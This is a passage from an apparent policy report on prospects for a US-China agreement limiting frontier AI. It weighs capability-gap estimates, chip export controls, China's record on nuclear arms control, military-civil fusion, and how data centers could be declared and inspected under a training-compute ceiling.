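| No rule | 118 | 112 | 6 points |
| Freeze: each side stops at today's level | 100 | 94 | 6 points, for as long as the rule lasts |
| Ceiling at 97, leader keeps the model it has | 100 | 97 | 3 points |
| Ceiling at 97, leader must withdraw that model | 97 | 97 | None |
| Ceiling at 112 | 112 | 112 | None |

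The leader gains most from the freeze. The leader gives up future progress but keeps its advantage, and the follower can no longer close the gap by working harder. A ceiling at 97, which only the leader has passed, is better for the follower because it can keep improving for another three months. Who gains most from the ceiling depends on whether the leader may keep its existing model. If it may, the rule halves the gap and then preserves it. If the leader must withdraw the model, the two sides are level after three months, but the leader would be unlikely to agree and could easily hide a copy.

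A ceiling of 112, which is above both sides' current levels, helps the follower. The leader reaches it after a year, when the follower is at 106, and must then wait six months while the follower catches up.

The level of the limit also changes who needs the inspectors. Under a freeze, the follower has the stronger temptation to cheat, so inspection mainly restrains the follower. Under the high ceiling, the rule holds back only the leader between the twelfth and eighteenth months, and the follower would badly want proof that the leader had stopped. A Chinese government that expected to be the follower under a high ceiling would have its own reason to ask for verification.

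The example assumes that the follower keeps its speed after the leader stops, which may be wrong. Chinese developers learn from American models, and if their pace halved once there were no newer ones to learn from, catching up would take twelve months instead of six. The leader could also use that time to buy chips and improve its methods, then pull ahead quickly if the agreement collapsed. A follower that cannot buy enough chips might never reach the ceiling. Beijing would take these doubts seriously because the United States already restricts China's supply of chips.

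### How large the gap is

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines results from many tests into a single index and compares the dates on which American and Chinese models reached the same score. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, and never by less than four, according to La Opinión's *El plan de Anthropic y OpenAI para desacelerar la IA* (2026). This method measures the gap in time, which is what a negotiator needs, but it covers only models that outsiders can test and relies on tests that developers may have trained their models to pass.

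ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* gives a similar figure of six to seven months, and estimates that China would be 13 to 14 months behind if its developers could not follow closely behind American ones. Following closely lets them train on the outputs of American models (distillation), copy efficiency gains that others have already proven, and buy the same specialized training data at a lower price. The larger figure is much less certain because nobody has observed that situation.

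The most quoted figure in China is smaller still, at 2.7 percent. Qi (2026), in *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, a Global Times report, cited Stanford University's AI Index for this "overall performance gap" between the top American and Chinese models. According to *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), an analysis from Fudan University's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, the figure dates from March 2026 and comes from a single benchmark, Arena. Arena shows users two anonymous answers to the same question and turns their votes for the better one into ratings. A percentage difference between such ratings means little, because the scale has no natural zero. If the top models score about 1,500, a gap of 2.7 percent is about 40 points, and the usual rating formula implies that users would prefer the stronger model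 about 56 percent of the time. That is a narrow lead, but many ordinary users ask questions that both models can answer, so it is weak evidence of whether one model is much better at finding software vulnerabilities or doing AI research.

Other widely cited estimates compare open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with closed ones, which customers can use only through the developer. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, estimated in its December 2025 trends report that open-weight models lag by roughly four to eight months. Epoch estimated about three months in October 2025. Both estimates predate the Chinese open-weight releases of summer 2026, such as Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM-5.3, which JPMorgan analysts quoted by Qi placed close to the American frontier. But Moonshot acknowledges in its technical report that Kimi K3 trails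 the strongest American closed models, according to *The Evolution of U.S. Technology Policy toward China* (2026), a Center for Global AI Innovative Governance interview with the Fudan scholar Cai Cuihong.

The gap between open-weight and closed models is not the same as the gap between China and the United States, since Meta and OpenAI have released open-weight models and Alibaba keeps some of its models closed. The difference may soon matter more. *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (MacCarthy, 2026) argued in July that China was moving toward requiring its most capable models to be closed. Reuters and the Financial Times reported that month that the authorities were considering limits on overseas access to such models, although the heads of Chinese laboratories said they felt no pressure to close them, according to *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues,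 2026). If Beijing closed its best models, the measured lag of open-weight models would grow without any change in what Chinese developers could do.

US models that are not publicly available also distort the comparison. Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) describes how US export controls took Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models off the market for weeks. A comparison of publicly available models during those weeks would have understated the American lead.

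The American advantage looks larger in compute. Epoch's 2025 survey of AI supercomputers found about 75 percent of their combined performance in the United States and 15 percent in China, but the survey covered only an estimated 10 to 20 percent of the world's capacity and is now well over a year old. It also counted machines by location, which understates what Chinese companies can use. Practitioners at the Shanghai conference in July told Graylin and colleagues that Chinese developers still do most of their frontier training on recent Nvidia hardware that they reach through offshore partners. They also described Huawei's AI chips as about two generations behind the international leaders. Huawei compensates by joining up to 8,192 of its chips in one system, which helps with training but does less to cut the cost of running a model for customers.

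The measurements therefore suggest that six months, the figure in the example, is a reasonable guess for the gap between released American and Chinese models. They do not support the claim that the gap has effectively closed, and they do not show how much of China's progress depends on continued access to American models and offshore chips.

### Chip controls and the November rule

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Cai Cuihong describes US policy as widening steadily over three administrations, from individual companies such as Huawei to the whole chain of chip design, manufacturing equipment and memory, and then to competition over which country's AI systems the rest of the world adopts. From Beijing's perspective, a US proposal to limit frontier AI comes from a government that is already limiting China's AI development. Lizzi C. Lee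 of the Asia Society Policy Institute asked in the Los Angeles Times article *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development* (2026) that if Washington wants cooperation on safety while restricting access to compute, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?"

Some laboratories in China go further and argue that the controls make AI less safe, because developers with few chips are more likely to cut back on testing. Graylin and colleagues heard this from several people in Shanghai. The argument suits companies that want more chips, and extra chips would not necessarily go to testing, since Graylin and colleagues also found that Chinese laboratories mostly treat safety as regulatory compliance.

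Washington relaxed the controls slightly in 2026. In May the Commerce Department approved purchases of Nvidia's H200, a powerful chip but not the company's best, by about ten Chinese companies, with a limit of 75,000 chips each. Under rules issued in January, the US government would take a share of the revenue and the chips would pass through the United States for testing. According to Fudan University's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, these conditions raised fears in China of tampering and hidden access, and by late May Nvidia had not delivered any of the chips. Trump said that China had not approved the purchases because it wanted to develop its own chips, while the Fudan center blamed the American conditions. Either way, Beijing was not willing to accept more chips on whatever terms Washington set, and an offer of chips in return for verification might be worth less to it than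 Americans assume.

On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security closed part of the offshore route. Its new rule covers data centers anywhere in the world that give companies headquartered in China, or with a Chinese parent, access to more than a set amount of computing power. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) puts the threshold at 12 million units of "total processing performance", US regulators' measure of chip speed. That equals about 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*, while frontier training runs use tens of thousands.

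Anyone who knows that covered chips are going to such a data center now needs a license. Data centers that already serve Chinese companies at this scale have 90 days from 19 November to obtain one, and officials will decide case by case, according to Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026). The rule also requires licenses for chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where Washington thinks chips are likely to be diverted. The bureau said the rule was meant to stop companies from using remote computing to get around existing shipment restrictions.

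Beijing objected the next day. The commerce ministry said that Washington had "abused export controls" and departed from what the two presidents had agreed, and it threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted, as Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reported. The foreign ministry called the rule "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", according to Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China's access to AI chips*. China could retaliate by letting its suspension of a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States expire as scheduled later that month. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* quoted the economist Alicia Garcia Herrero, who thought Beijing would do better to negotiate with friendly officials around Trump than to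 bring back its rare earth controls.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credits the National Security Council and the Treasury, which Bessent runs, with writing the rule. In the AI talks, Chinese negotiators therefore face Bessent, who proposes openness about incidents but whose department has just tried to cut off much of Chinese companies' computing power.

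### What a declaration of chips would reveal

Even just declaring how many chips China has would be uncomfortable for Beijing, because it would give Washington a figure that American officials now have to estimate. A low total would show that US export controls were working and might encourage the United States to keep them. If the total were high, members of Congress would cite it as proof that the controls leaked and ask for tighter ones.

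A useful declaration would also have to list chips by type, including some that American law bars from China. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced AI chips into China in 2024, a wide range that reflects how little outsiders know. If inspectors could match serial numbers with sales records, American prosecutors could trace the dealers, and the Chinese companies that held the chips could face sanctions. A Chinese official who approved the list would in effect be handing over evidence against Chinese companies.

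Negotiators could reduce this risk by having each side declare its total compute instead of individual chips, or by agreeing that neither side would use declared information to enforce export controls. A US administration would have trouble making that promise credible, since Congress could demand the data.

Offshore computing also makes verification harder, because a Chinese company can train a model in Malaysia on someone else's machines, which a list of data centers inside China would miss. The November rule may partly help with this, since US regulators now expect exporters to keep records of whether an overseas data center's customers have Chinese owners. Washington would learn something about Chinese use of foreign compute without Beijing's consent, and could compare it with China's declarations. That might make a declaration more reliable, though Chinese officials could reasonably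 see it as another way for the United States to catch them out.

### The refusal of three-way nuclear talks

China has consistently refused similar limits on its nuclear weapons. In 2019 and 2020, the first Trump administration pressed it to join arms control talks with the United States and Russia, but China stayed away from a meeting in Vienna in June 2020. The following month Fu Cong, then head of the foreign ministry's arms control department, said that China would gladly take part if the United States cut its arsenal to China's level, but that he knew this would not happen. When Trump raised the idea again in August 2025, the ministry's Guo Jiakun called it "neither reasonable nor realistic" because the two countries' nuclear forces were not comparable.

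The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated that at the start of 2025 Russia had about 5,460 nuclear warheads, the United States about 5,180 and China about 600, including retired warheads awaiting dismantlement. But China is narrowing the gap, and the Pentagon has projected that it will have more than 1,000 operational warheads by 2030. A government that expects to be much stronger in a few years has a reason to delay negotiations, whatever it says about fairness.

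Fear of being locked into inferiority only partly explains the refusal. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads until it expired in February 2026. A limit at that level would have left China plenty of room to grow. But China would also have had to declare where its forces were and admit inspectors, and a small arsenal depends more than a large one on the enemy not knowing where it is. The side that is behind can therefore reject verification even when the limit itself would not constrain it. For AI, the equivalent would be revealing the number, type and location of China's chips.

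On 6 November 2023, Sun Xiaobo of the Chinese foreign ministry met Mallory Stewart of the State Department in Washington for the two countries' first bilateral arms control consultation in almost five years. No second round followed. In July 2024 the ministry announced that it had suspended discussion of one, citing American arms sales to Taiwan. The suspension shows that a dispute over another issue can close a technical channel. It is weaker evidence about the role of the capability gap, because the ministry did not cite China's smaller arsenal.

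China has accepted one nuclear limit that preserved a large American lead. When it signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in September 1996, it had conducted 45 tests, while the United States had conducted more than 1,000. China had carried out its last test two months earlier, so it probably had the data it most needed by then. Neither country has ratified the treaty. The case suggests that Beijing can accept a limit that keeps it behind once it considers its own capability sufficient. Chinese officials have not said what level of AI capability they would consider sufficient.

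Sun Chenghao, also of Tsinghua, expects little movement where the two subjects meet. He wrote in June that secrecy over nuclear weapons made mutual transparency difficult in the near term, and that verification problems and a lack of trust made it harder still. He recommended starting with less sensitive areas.

### Chinese replies to the calls for a slowdown

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the American developer Anthropic, called for the industry to slow down, though not to stop training models, so that safety work could keep pace. He proposed placing independent evaluators inside companies, then coordinating among companies in democratic countries, and eventually coordinating worldwide (Kumari 2026, *AI slow down*). He accepted that global pacing would need China's cooperation. But he warned that a Chinese lead in AI would be a grave danger, and urged Washington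 to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment out of China and to crack down on smuggling and remote access.

Chinese officials responded mostly to the part of Amodei's essay about China. Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global governance of AI. The commerce ministry was harsher, calling the essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI", according to *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026). Stan objected that the ministry was treating one executive's blog post as American policy. The objection is fair, since Trump had rejected a slowdown that same weekend. But two months later the administration restricted remote access to chips, one of the measures Amodei had asked for.

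An editorial in the state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" and said its real aim was to hold back Chinese AI and shut China out of global governance, according to NDTV's *Chinese Media Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call As "Cold War Playbook"*. The editorial also objected that excluding China would raise the risk of losing control of AI, thereby acknowledging that the risk is real.

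The experts the paper interviewed emphasized different points. Xiang Ligang, a commentator on telecoms policy, focused on the contradiction between seeking China's cooperation and trying to widen the US lead over it. Xiao Qian pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, doubted that anyone would slow down: "They all want others to slow down while they keep running." Zhou Mi, of a research academy under the commerce ministry, blamed an American habit of assuming that others would treat the United States as it treats them, and called for coordination between the major economies.

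These replies are good evidence that Beijing will reject a slowdown that comes with tighter chip controls. Amodei's plan calls for the leader to slow down but would also slow the follower, so the gap could survive or even grow. None of the reported replies discusses a ceiling that would apply equally to both countries, or whether China would let anyone check one. A post from the state broadcaster CCTV shortly before the September talks came closer to a negotiating position. It called for the two countries to separate genuine security threats from ordinary technological competition. The Center for American Progress also quotes a Chinese proposal for "joint testing and possible regulation" of capabilities that could do serious harm. Joint testing might satisfy a follower better than a general slowdown, because it would leave most of the competition unrestricted.

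### Why the gap could make limits attractive

Bessent, by contrast, said in May that the American lead was the reason China wanted to discuss guardrails, according to the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance. He has an interest in presenting the lead as a diplomatic asset, but the logic is sound, because the side that is behind has more to fear from what the leader might build next. MacCarthy writes that China's leaders worry about the United States using advanced models to attack Chinese networks, and a limit on such models would restrain American developers first.

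The Center for American Progress adds a domestic motive. The Communist Party probably believes it can control Chinese laboratories, so it would see more danger in an American company releasing a model too early under pressure from competitors and investors. An uncontrolled system that caused chaos across China could threaten the Party's rule. This is an inference from the Party's interests, but people in China told Graylin and colleagues that regulators there concentrate on controlling information and that losing control of AI is largely absent from the laboratories' priorities, although some safety institutions are paying it more attention.

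A follower could also want a limit for competitive reasons. A ceiling on the compute in a single training run would remove part of the largest American advantage, if Chinese developers could reach it. American companies would still benefit from better methods, but they could no longer get ahead by using far more chips. This is the high-ceiling case from the example, in which the leader has to wait.

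ChinaTalk's analysis suggests that a delay in American releases might help China less than it appears. If American companies held back each model for an extra six months, Chinese developers would lose about six months of new models to learn from, and the real gap might hardly change. Restricting American companies' compute would reduce their lead more, though probably not eliminate it. The article concludes that the United States could slow down on its own without an agreement. If Chinese officials reached the same conclusion, they would have less to gain from offering verification in return for an American pause. In September, Bessent ruled out a pause because "the Chinese won't pause".

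## Military-civil fusion: why Chinese AI facilities are hard to declare and inspect

A ceiling that Beijing considered fair would still have to cover computers that the Chinese armed forces use or could use. Under its policy of military-civil fusion, the Chinese state encourages the civilian economy and the armed forces to share technology, companies and facilities. If the policy reached every large AI site, Beijing could not declare a data center without disclosing something about its armed forces, and foreign inspectors could not be sure that a commercial site had no military use. There is good evidence that the companies and universities supplying the military also work for civilian customers, but much less evidence that military and civilian work share the buildings that China would have to open to inspectors.

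### A policy without a statute

Military-civil fusion is a Communist Party strategy that officials carry out through procurement rules, subsidies and parts of several laws, rather than a single statute. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) traces the idea to 1978, when Deng Xiaoping encouraged military-linked state companies to make civilian goods. Hu Jintao introduced the present term in 2007. Xi Jinping made fusion a national strategy in 2015, and under him the civilian economy is also supposed to strengthen the armed forces. Beijing has used the term less in public in recent years, but McFaul and colleagues think its goals for the defense sector have not changed.

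The most important law for data center owners is probably the National Defense Mobilization Law of 2010. Once the state declares a mobilization, it can requisition civilian resources, and their owners must comply. Any large Chinese data center could therefore serve the military in a war, whoever its customers are today. But many governments have similar emergency powers, and inspectors can't tell from those powers what a data center is doing now. In peacetime, fusion works mainly through contracts, and many of those are public.

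### Who sells AI to the Chinese military

McFaul and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) collected 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the People's Liberation Army published between January 2023 and December 2024. The winners included 1,560 organizations, and the researchers looked closely at the 338 that had won at least two contracts. Of these, 243 were companies that report no state ownership. Together they won 764 contracts, more than either the state-owned companies or the research institutions.

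The traditional suppliers still had the larger contracts. Eleven of the top fifteen winners were state-owned companies or defense-affiliated research institutions. Contracts averaged about $747,000 for state-owned companies and $170,000 for newer vendors. The most successful newer vendor was iFlytek Digital, with 20 contracts, including one for a speech-processing and translation system. It was a subsidiary of the voice-recognition company iFlytek until 2021, and iFlytek executives were among its later owners.

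The 2,090 notices that included a price totaled only $535.5 million over two years, but the data omit classified contracts and some notices from early 2023. The count also uses a broad definition of AI that includes drone simulators and logistics systems, so it is a poor measure of military demand for frontier models. The upward trend is clearer than the scale of demand. The number of notices from May to December rose by about a fifth, from 1,039 in 2023 to 1,249 in 2024.

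The pattern is also several years old. CSET's *Harnessed Lightning* concluded in 2021 that fusion was helping the military buy commercial technology from private Chinese companies and from abroad. The report was based on 343 AI contract notices from the armed forces and state-owned defense companies, dated April to November 2020, which are available in CSET's *Raw Data Used in the Production of Harnessed Lightning*.

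Civilian universities also supply the military. Chin's *China Is Using the Private Sector to Advance Military AI* reports that Shanghai Jiao Tong University won 14 public defense contracts for AI-related systems in 2023 and 2024. The work included a maritime "kill web", help with tracking fast-moving targets, and software to generate designs for underwater drones. The contracts do not show whether this work is done in the same building as the university's computing center, where an inspector might go to check a civilian training run.

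*China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examined thousands of public requests for proposals from the same two years. The military asked for systems to help commanders choose targets, algorithms to combine data from many sensors, and tools that use public information for strategic decisions. Some of these jobs could use a general-purpose language model, while others need only a small program trained on radar or sonar data, which a ceiling on frontier AI would not affect.

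### Models that need no contract

The armed forces can also use a commercial model without hiring its developer. Reuters reported in October 2025 that about a dozen Chinese military tenders that year had mentioned DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, and one had mentioned Alibaba's Qwen. In 2024 Reuters found that Chinese researchers, some of them at a military academy, had built a military tool on Llama, an American model from Meta. Meta said it had not authorized this use.

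A senior American official told Reuters in June 2025 that DeepSeek had willingly supported China's military and intelligence operations. That would be more serious than a military unit downloading one of DeepSeek's public models, but Washington did not publish evidence for it. The difference matters for inspection because, if the armed forces only run DeepSeek's models on their own computers, DeepSeek's data centers would contain no military work for inspectors to find.

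### American lists and Chinese denials

Since 2021, Congress has required the Pentagon to publish a list of "Chinese military companies" that operate in the United States. The legal definition covers companies that contribute to military-civil fusion, so a company can qualify without making weapons. The January 2025 edition named 134 companies and added Tencent, one of China's largest cloud providers. Tencent called its inclusion "clearly a mistake" and said it was not a military company or supplier. In February 2026 the Pentagon posted an edition that also named Alibaba and Baidu, then withdrew it. Alibaba denied being a military company or part of any fusion strategy.

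Being on the list is weaker evidence than a contract. The smartphone maker Xiaomi sued over its inclusion on an earlier version, and a federal judge blocked the decision in March 2021. The Pentagon had relied partly on Xiaomi's investments in 5G and AI and on a state award to its founder. Other companies have lost similar cases, including the drone maker DJI in September 2025. The companies' denials are also weak evidence, because a company that admitted to military work could lose American customers and suppliers.

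Beijing does not deny that it has a military-civil fusion policy. Its spokesmen have said that many countries, including the United States, combine civilian and military development, and they accuse Washington of overstretching the concept of national security with discriminatory lists of Chinese companies. These lists could also discourage declarations, because a Chinese cloud company that told American inspectors it had a military customer would give Washington grounds to list it.

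### Detection and disclosure

Nearly every technology that states have tried to limit also has civilian uses, so fusion alone cannot explain why some agreements work and others fail. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) offers an explanation based on two properties of the technology. The first is how easily an observer can distinguish military from civilian uses. When this is difficult, states need closer monitoring to detect cheating. The second is how deeply the technology is built into the armed forces and the wider economy. When it is widely used in both, an inspector checking one thing will learn about many others, so governments are more likely to refuse access.

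States are most likely to reach an agreement when a technology has recognizable military forms and few uses. When its military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart and it is widely used, states need intrusive inspections but cannot tolerate them. Vaynman and Volpe call this the "dead zone". They tested the idea on 24 weapons technologies, dividing some into periods to make 29 cases. Five cases fell in the dead zone, and only one of those produced an agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no verification system.

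The first four rows of the table follow their classification. The last row applies the same questions to frontier AI.

| Technology | Distinguishing military from civilian use | Breadth of use | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear, 1945–2020 | Hard | Few military or civilian uses | Agreement with intrusive inspections |
| Chemical, 1850–2020 | Hard | Few military uses, many civilian | Agreement with intrusive inspections |
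| Biological, 1953–2020 | Hard | Few military uses, many civilian | Agreement without verification |
| Cyber, 1969–2020 | Hard | Many military and civilian uses | Talks but no agreement |
| Frontier AI | Very hard for a finished model, easier for a very large training run | Few sites can train one, but a finished model has many uses | No agreement |

Military and civilian uses of frontier AI are hard to tell apart. Vaynman and Volpe judge this by a technology's physical form, how it is developed and deployed, and the time needed to convert a civilian system to military use. Military and commercial models can run on the same chips in the same data center, and developers train them in much the same way. A country seeking a nuclear bomb must still turn its uranium or plutonium into a weapon, while a military unit might adapt a finished language model in days by giving it new data and instructions.

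The second question separates AI from nuclear technology even more clearly. In 1967, West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would use visits to steal industrial secrets about nuclear technology. Vaynman and Volpe found that the officials did not raise concerns about security beyond the nuclear program, because a reactor reveals little about tanks or aircraft. A large AI site, by contrast, may serve banks, hospitals, weapons designers and intelligence analysts. Chemicals are a closer comparison, since civilian industry uses them widely. Chemical companies pressed for limits on inspection to protect their trade secrets, but governments still agreed on an intrusive system.

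Vaynman and Volpe conclude that attempts to control AI will face "insurmountable challenges", but their own results are less discouraging. They give chemical and modern biological technology the same scores on both properties, yet chemical weapons have an inspection system and biological weapons do not. Something other than these two properties must explain the difference, perhaps the negotiators' choices or the available methods of checking.

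How hard Chinese AI facilities are to inspect depends partly on what the agreement forbids. If it allowed civilian AI but banned military AI, inspectors would have to tell the two apart, which they probably could not do. A ceiling on compute would apply to every training run regardless of purpose, so inspectors would only need to find out whether anyone had carried out a very large one. Access would still expose other secrets, but inspectors would have much less need to distinguish civilian from military uses.

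*Beyond Dualism* (2025), by Qi Haotian of Peking University, reaches a similar conclusion by comparing how severe an AI risk is with how easily states can identify it. Qi expects rivalry over severe risks that are hard to identify, as in military command systems, but sees room for joint control of severe risks that are easier to identify. Both approaches favor a rule about something inspectors can observe.

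### One data center, three customers

Suppose a cloud company runs a data center in inland China with 20,000 AI chips. It uses 12,000 for its own models and its commercial customers, a university leases 3,000 for research, and a military institute rents 5,000 to analyze satellite images. Suppose also that the United States and China have agreed to declare large data centers and to ban any training run above 10^26 operations, the threshold the US government used for a 2023 reporting rule.

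A basic declaration would give the address, the owner, the electricity supply, and the number and type of chips. American military planners would already know about a building this size, but the declaration would show them how valuable a target it was. If the form also asked for customers, it would reveal the military institute's computing power. The cloud company would then risk being put on an American blacklist, and the university could lose foreign partners. If Beijing declared only the 15,000 civilian chips, inspectors would either find 5,000 undeclared chips or be kept out of the hall that held them.

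Inside, inspectors could count the chips in each hall and see how the network connected them, which would help show whether all 20,000 could work on one training run. They could not see what the chips were working on, because a machine that translates hotel reservations looks the same as one that translates intercepted radio messages. But the military hall's electricity records could give American intelligence information unrelated to the training ceiling, such as whether power use rose sharply during exercises near Taiwan.

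Even the division into halls is optimistic, because many cloud customers rent computing by the hour. One chip might serve the university in the morning and the military institute at night. The military part of the site would then be a changing share of its computing time rather than a separate physical area.

Beijing could avoid these problems by leaving the data center off the list, but the agreement would lose much of its value. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, roughly what Nvidia's H100 achieves in training, all 20,000 chips together could reach the banned level in about 145 days. The military institute's 5,000 chips would need about 19 months on their own, but four exempt halls of that size would also need about 145 days if they worked together without much loss of speed.

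The exemption would probably grow, too. If a government could remove a site from inspection by giving it a military contract, it would have a strong incentive to do so, and a company that disliked inspectors might welcome the contract. If the rule exempted any organization that did military business, the 1,560 contract winners could claim exemption immediately. The other side could not check whether an exemption was justified, because checking would require the access that the exemption denied.

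### What the remedies give up

The simplest remedy is to exclude military sites openly and inspect the rest. The Non-Proliferation Treaty offers a precedent. It does not require the five nuclear powers it recognizes to open their weapons facilities, and China lets international inspectors into only some of its civilian nuclear facilities. These exemptions are tolerable because the treaty's inspections are meant to stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons. An AI agreement between Washington and Beijing, however, would be meant to restrain the two of them, and it would exempt the sites each feared most. The governments could reduce this problem by capping the number of chips at exempt sites, but neither could verify the cap without inspecting the other's sites.

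Beijing could make the exclusion cleaner by moving military customers out of commercial data centers. Vaynman and Volpe describe how a similar separation helped arms control in space and missiles. In 1964 the superpowers failed to agree on a missile freeze, partly because the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for its space program and its missiles. Washington wanted inspectors at both, and Moscow refused. By the early 1970s military missiles were mostly in underground silos and looked different from space rockets, so the United States could drop its demand for inspections.

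Separating military from civilian computing would leave more of China's chips idle while it is short of advanced ones. It would also go against military-civil fusion, which Xi has made a national strategy, and concentrate military computing in fewer buildings that an enemy could identify. The armed forces could still use civilian models, but a compute ceiling would not require preventing that.

Managed access would keep a mixed site in the agreement but limit what inspectors could see there. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a host cover sensitive equipment, remove papers, log off computers and limit inspectors to some buildings they choose at random. These measures work at a chemical plant because inspectors are looking for chemicals. In a data center, inspectors would need to examine the computers themselves, so negotiators would have to write new rules about which records and machines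 stayed visible. Every restriction would protect the military customer but leave inspectors less certain.

Counting chips without examining what they compute would avoid most of the difficulty of inspecting sites that mix military and civilian work. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes that inspectors visit data centers, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. Inspectors would track chips from the factory onward instead of searching for secret buildings, because few companies make advanced chips and several data centers can now train one model together. Beijing could start this kind of check without new technology and without showing anyone its code. But inspectors who knew that a data center had 20,000 chips would still not know whether those chips had just finished an illegal training run.

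To narrow that gap, Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting how fast data can move between groups of chips. A group of, say, 128 chips could have fast connections inside it and very slow ones to the outside. The military institute could still run a finished model, because sending text in and out takes little capacity, but it could not easily combine thousands of chips to train a new one. Scher and Thiergart think small changes to existing technology would be enough. Inspectors would not need to see code, but they would need to enter the military hall to check the connections. The institute would also have to give up large training runs there, so an army that wanted to train its own frontier model would refuse.

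Exempting small data centers would spare both governments a lot of work. Scher and Thiergart warn that this is risky, because sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each, the size of the military hall in the example, could jointly carry out a large training run. Privacy-preserving checks, which could confirm one fact about a workload without revealing the rest, might eventually make some of these sacrifices unnecessary.

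In an essay in the Tsinghua collection by Xiao and colleagues, Qi Haotian went further than Chinese officials have. He suggested that the two countries might in future share limited information about testing and algorithm safety, even in the military field, to make each more transparent to the other. He was writing about how to avoid misjudgment and did not propose inspections.

### American data centers have military customers too

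Leading American AI laboratories work for the military. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI for military uses of frontier AI. In 2022, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle won shares of a military cloud contract worth up to $9 billion. *Every Marine AI Warrior* (2026), a blog post about the Marine Corps, describes the Pentagon's internal AI platform, GenAI.mil, which offers xAI's Grok and OpenAI's ChatGPT. According to the post, more than a million people used the platform in about its first two months, though a blog is a weak source for the exact figure. CSET judged in 2021 that the American and Chinese armed forces were investing roughly the same amount in AI.

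American companies can turn down military work more easily than Chinese ones, and American contracts are more public. But these differences would not help a Chinese inspector in a Virginia data center, who would find the same locked halls and identical racks as an inspector in China.

Washington has refused inspection on these grounds before. During the 1978–79 talks on anti-satellite weapons, the Soviet Union repeatedly asked to include the Space Shuttle, which could in theory approach and damage a satellite. The United States insisted that the shuttle was civilian but struggled to find a way for Moscow to verify this, according to Vaynman and Volpe. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that inspecting space systems could create an "unacceptable risk" by disclosing information about them. A Chinese general could make the same argument about a data center. An exemption for military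 sites might be one of the easier clauses for the two governments to agree on.

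## Reciprocity: whether equal inspection on both sides would be enough

Chinese authorities have asked for reciprocity before, in the Data Security Law and in the 2022 audit agreement. A Chinese leader could justify American inspectors in Guizhou more easily if Chinese inspectors were also working in Virginia. But having inspectors in Virginia would not protect any secrets in Guizhou, so equal inspection rights might make inspection fairer without making it safe enough for Beijing to accept.

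### Cai Cuihong's three principles

The fullest published version of the Chinese demand appeared in China Daily on 14 May 2026, during Trump's visit to Beijing. *Shared safety responsibility* (Cai, 2026) proposed reciprocity, boundaries and openness as principles for AI guardrails. Cai is a Fudan scholar and does not speak for the government, but China Daily is a state newspaper aimed at foreign readers.

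Under reciprocity, she would have the two countries exchange views on classifying risks, reporting safety incidents, evaluating models, red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses), detecting deepfakes and tracing where content came from. She would also support shared risk terms and evaluation formats. But she opposes a process in which one side writes the standards and the other submits to inspection, and she does not want one country's test results to count as an international standard.

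Her boundaries would limit the talks to dangers such as cyberattacks, AI-enabled fraud and loss of control in autonomous systems, and to red lines in nuclear command. Security rules would not extend to civilian AI, open-source models, cloud services or the movement of researchers. Openness means giving the United Nations, standards bodies, BRICS and developing countries a role, so that a few powers do not write the rules alone.

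Cai's firmest refusal is in her discussion of reciprocity, where she writes that safety evaluation should not become "a pretext for intrusive audits of model weights, training data or core engineering parameters". Equal inspection rights would probably not satisfy her, because she seems to object to the audits themselves and not only to one-sided ones. She lists the things she wants to protect, and she does not offer to accept such audits if American companies accept them too. However, the words "pretext" and "intrusive" leave some room for negotiation.

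The refusal covers less than it seems to. Several leading Chinese developers publish the weights of their models, so an audit of those weights would reveal nothing new. An audit would matter for unreleased models, and for the most capable ones if Beijing decides to keep them closed. Training data and engineering parameters are more sensitive, because developers usually keep them private even when they publish the weights. Cai does not mention counting chips or checking a data center's electricity use. A limited count would not contradict her list, though its omission does not mean she would accept one.

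### Enough inspection, but not too much

Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that states refuse even reciprocal inspections because inspectors also see things unrelated to the agreement. They use this to explain why states keep paying for arms races when agreed limits could leave them all better off. Fear of cheating cannot be the whole explanation, since a state can prove that it is complying by letting the other side inspect.

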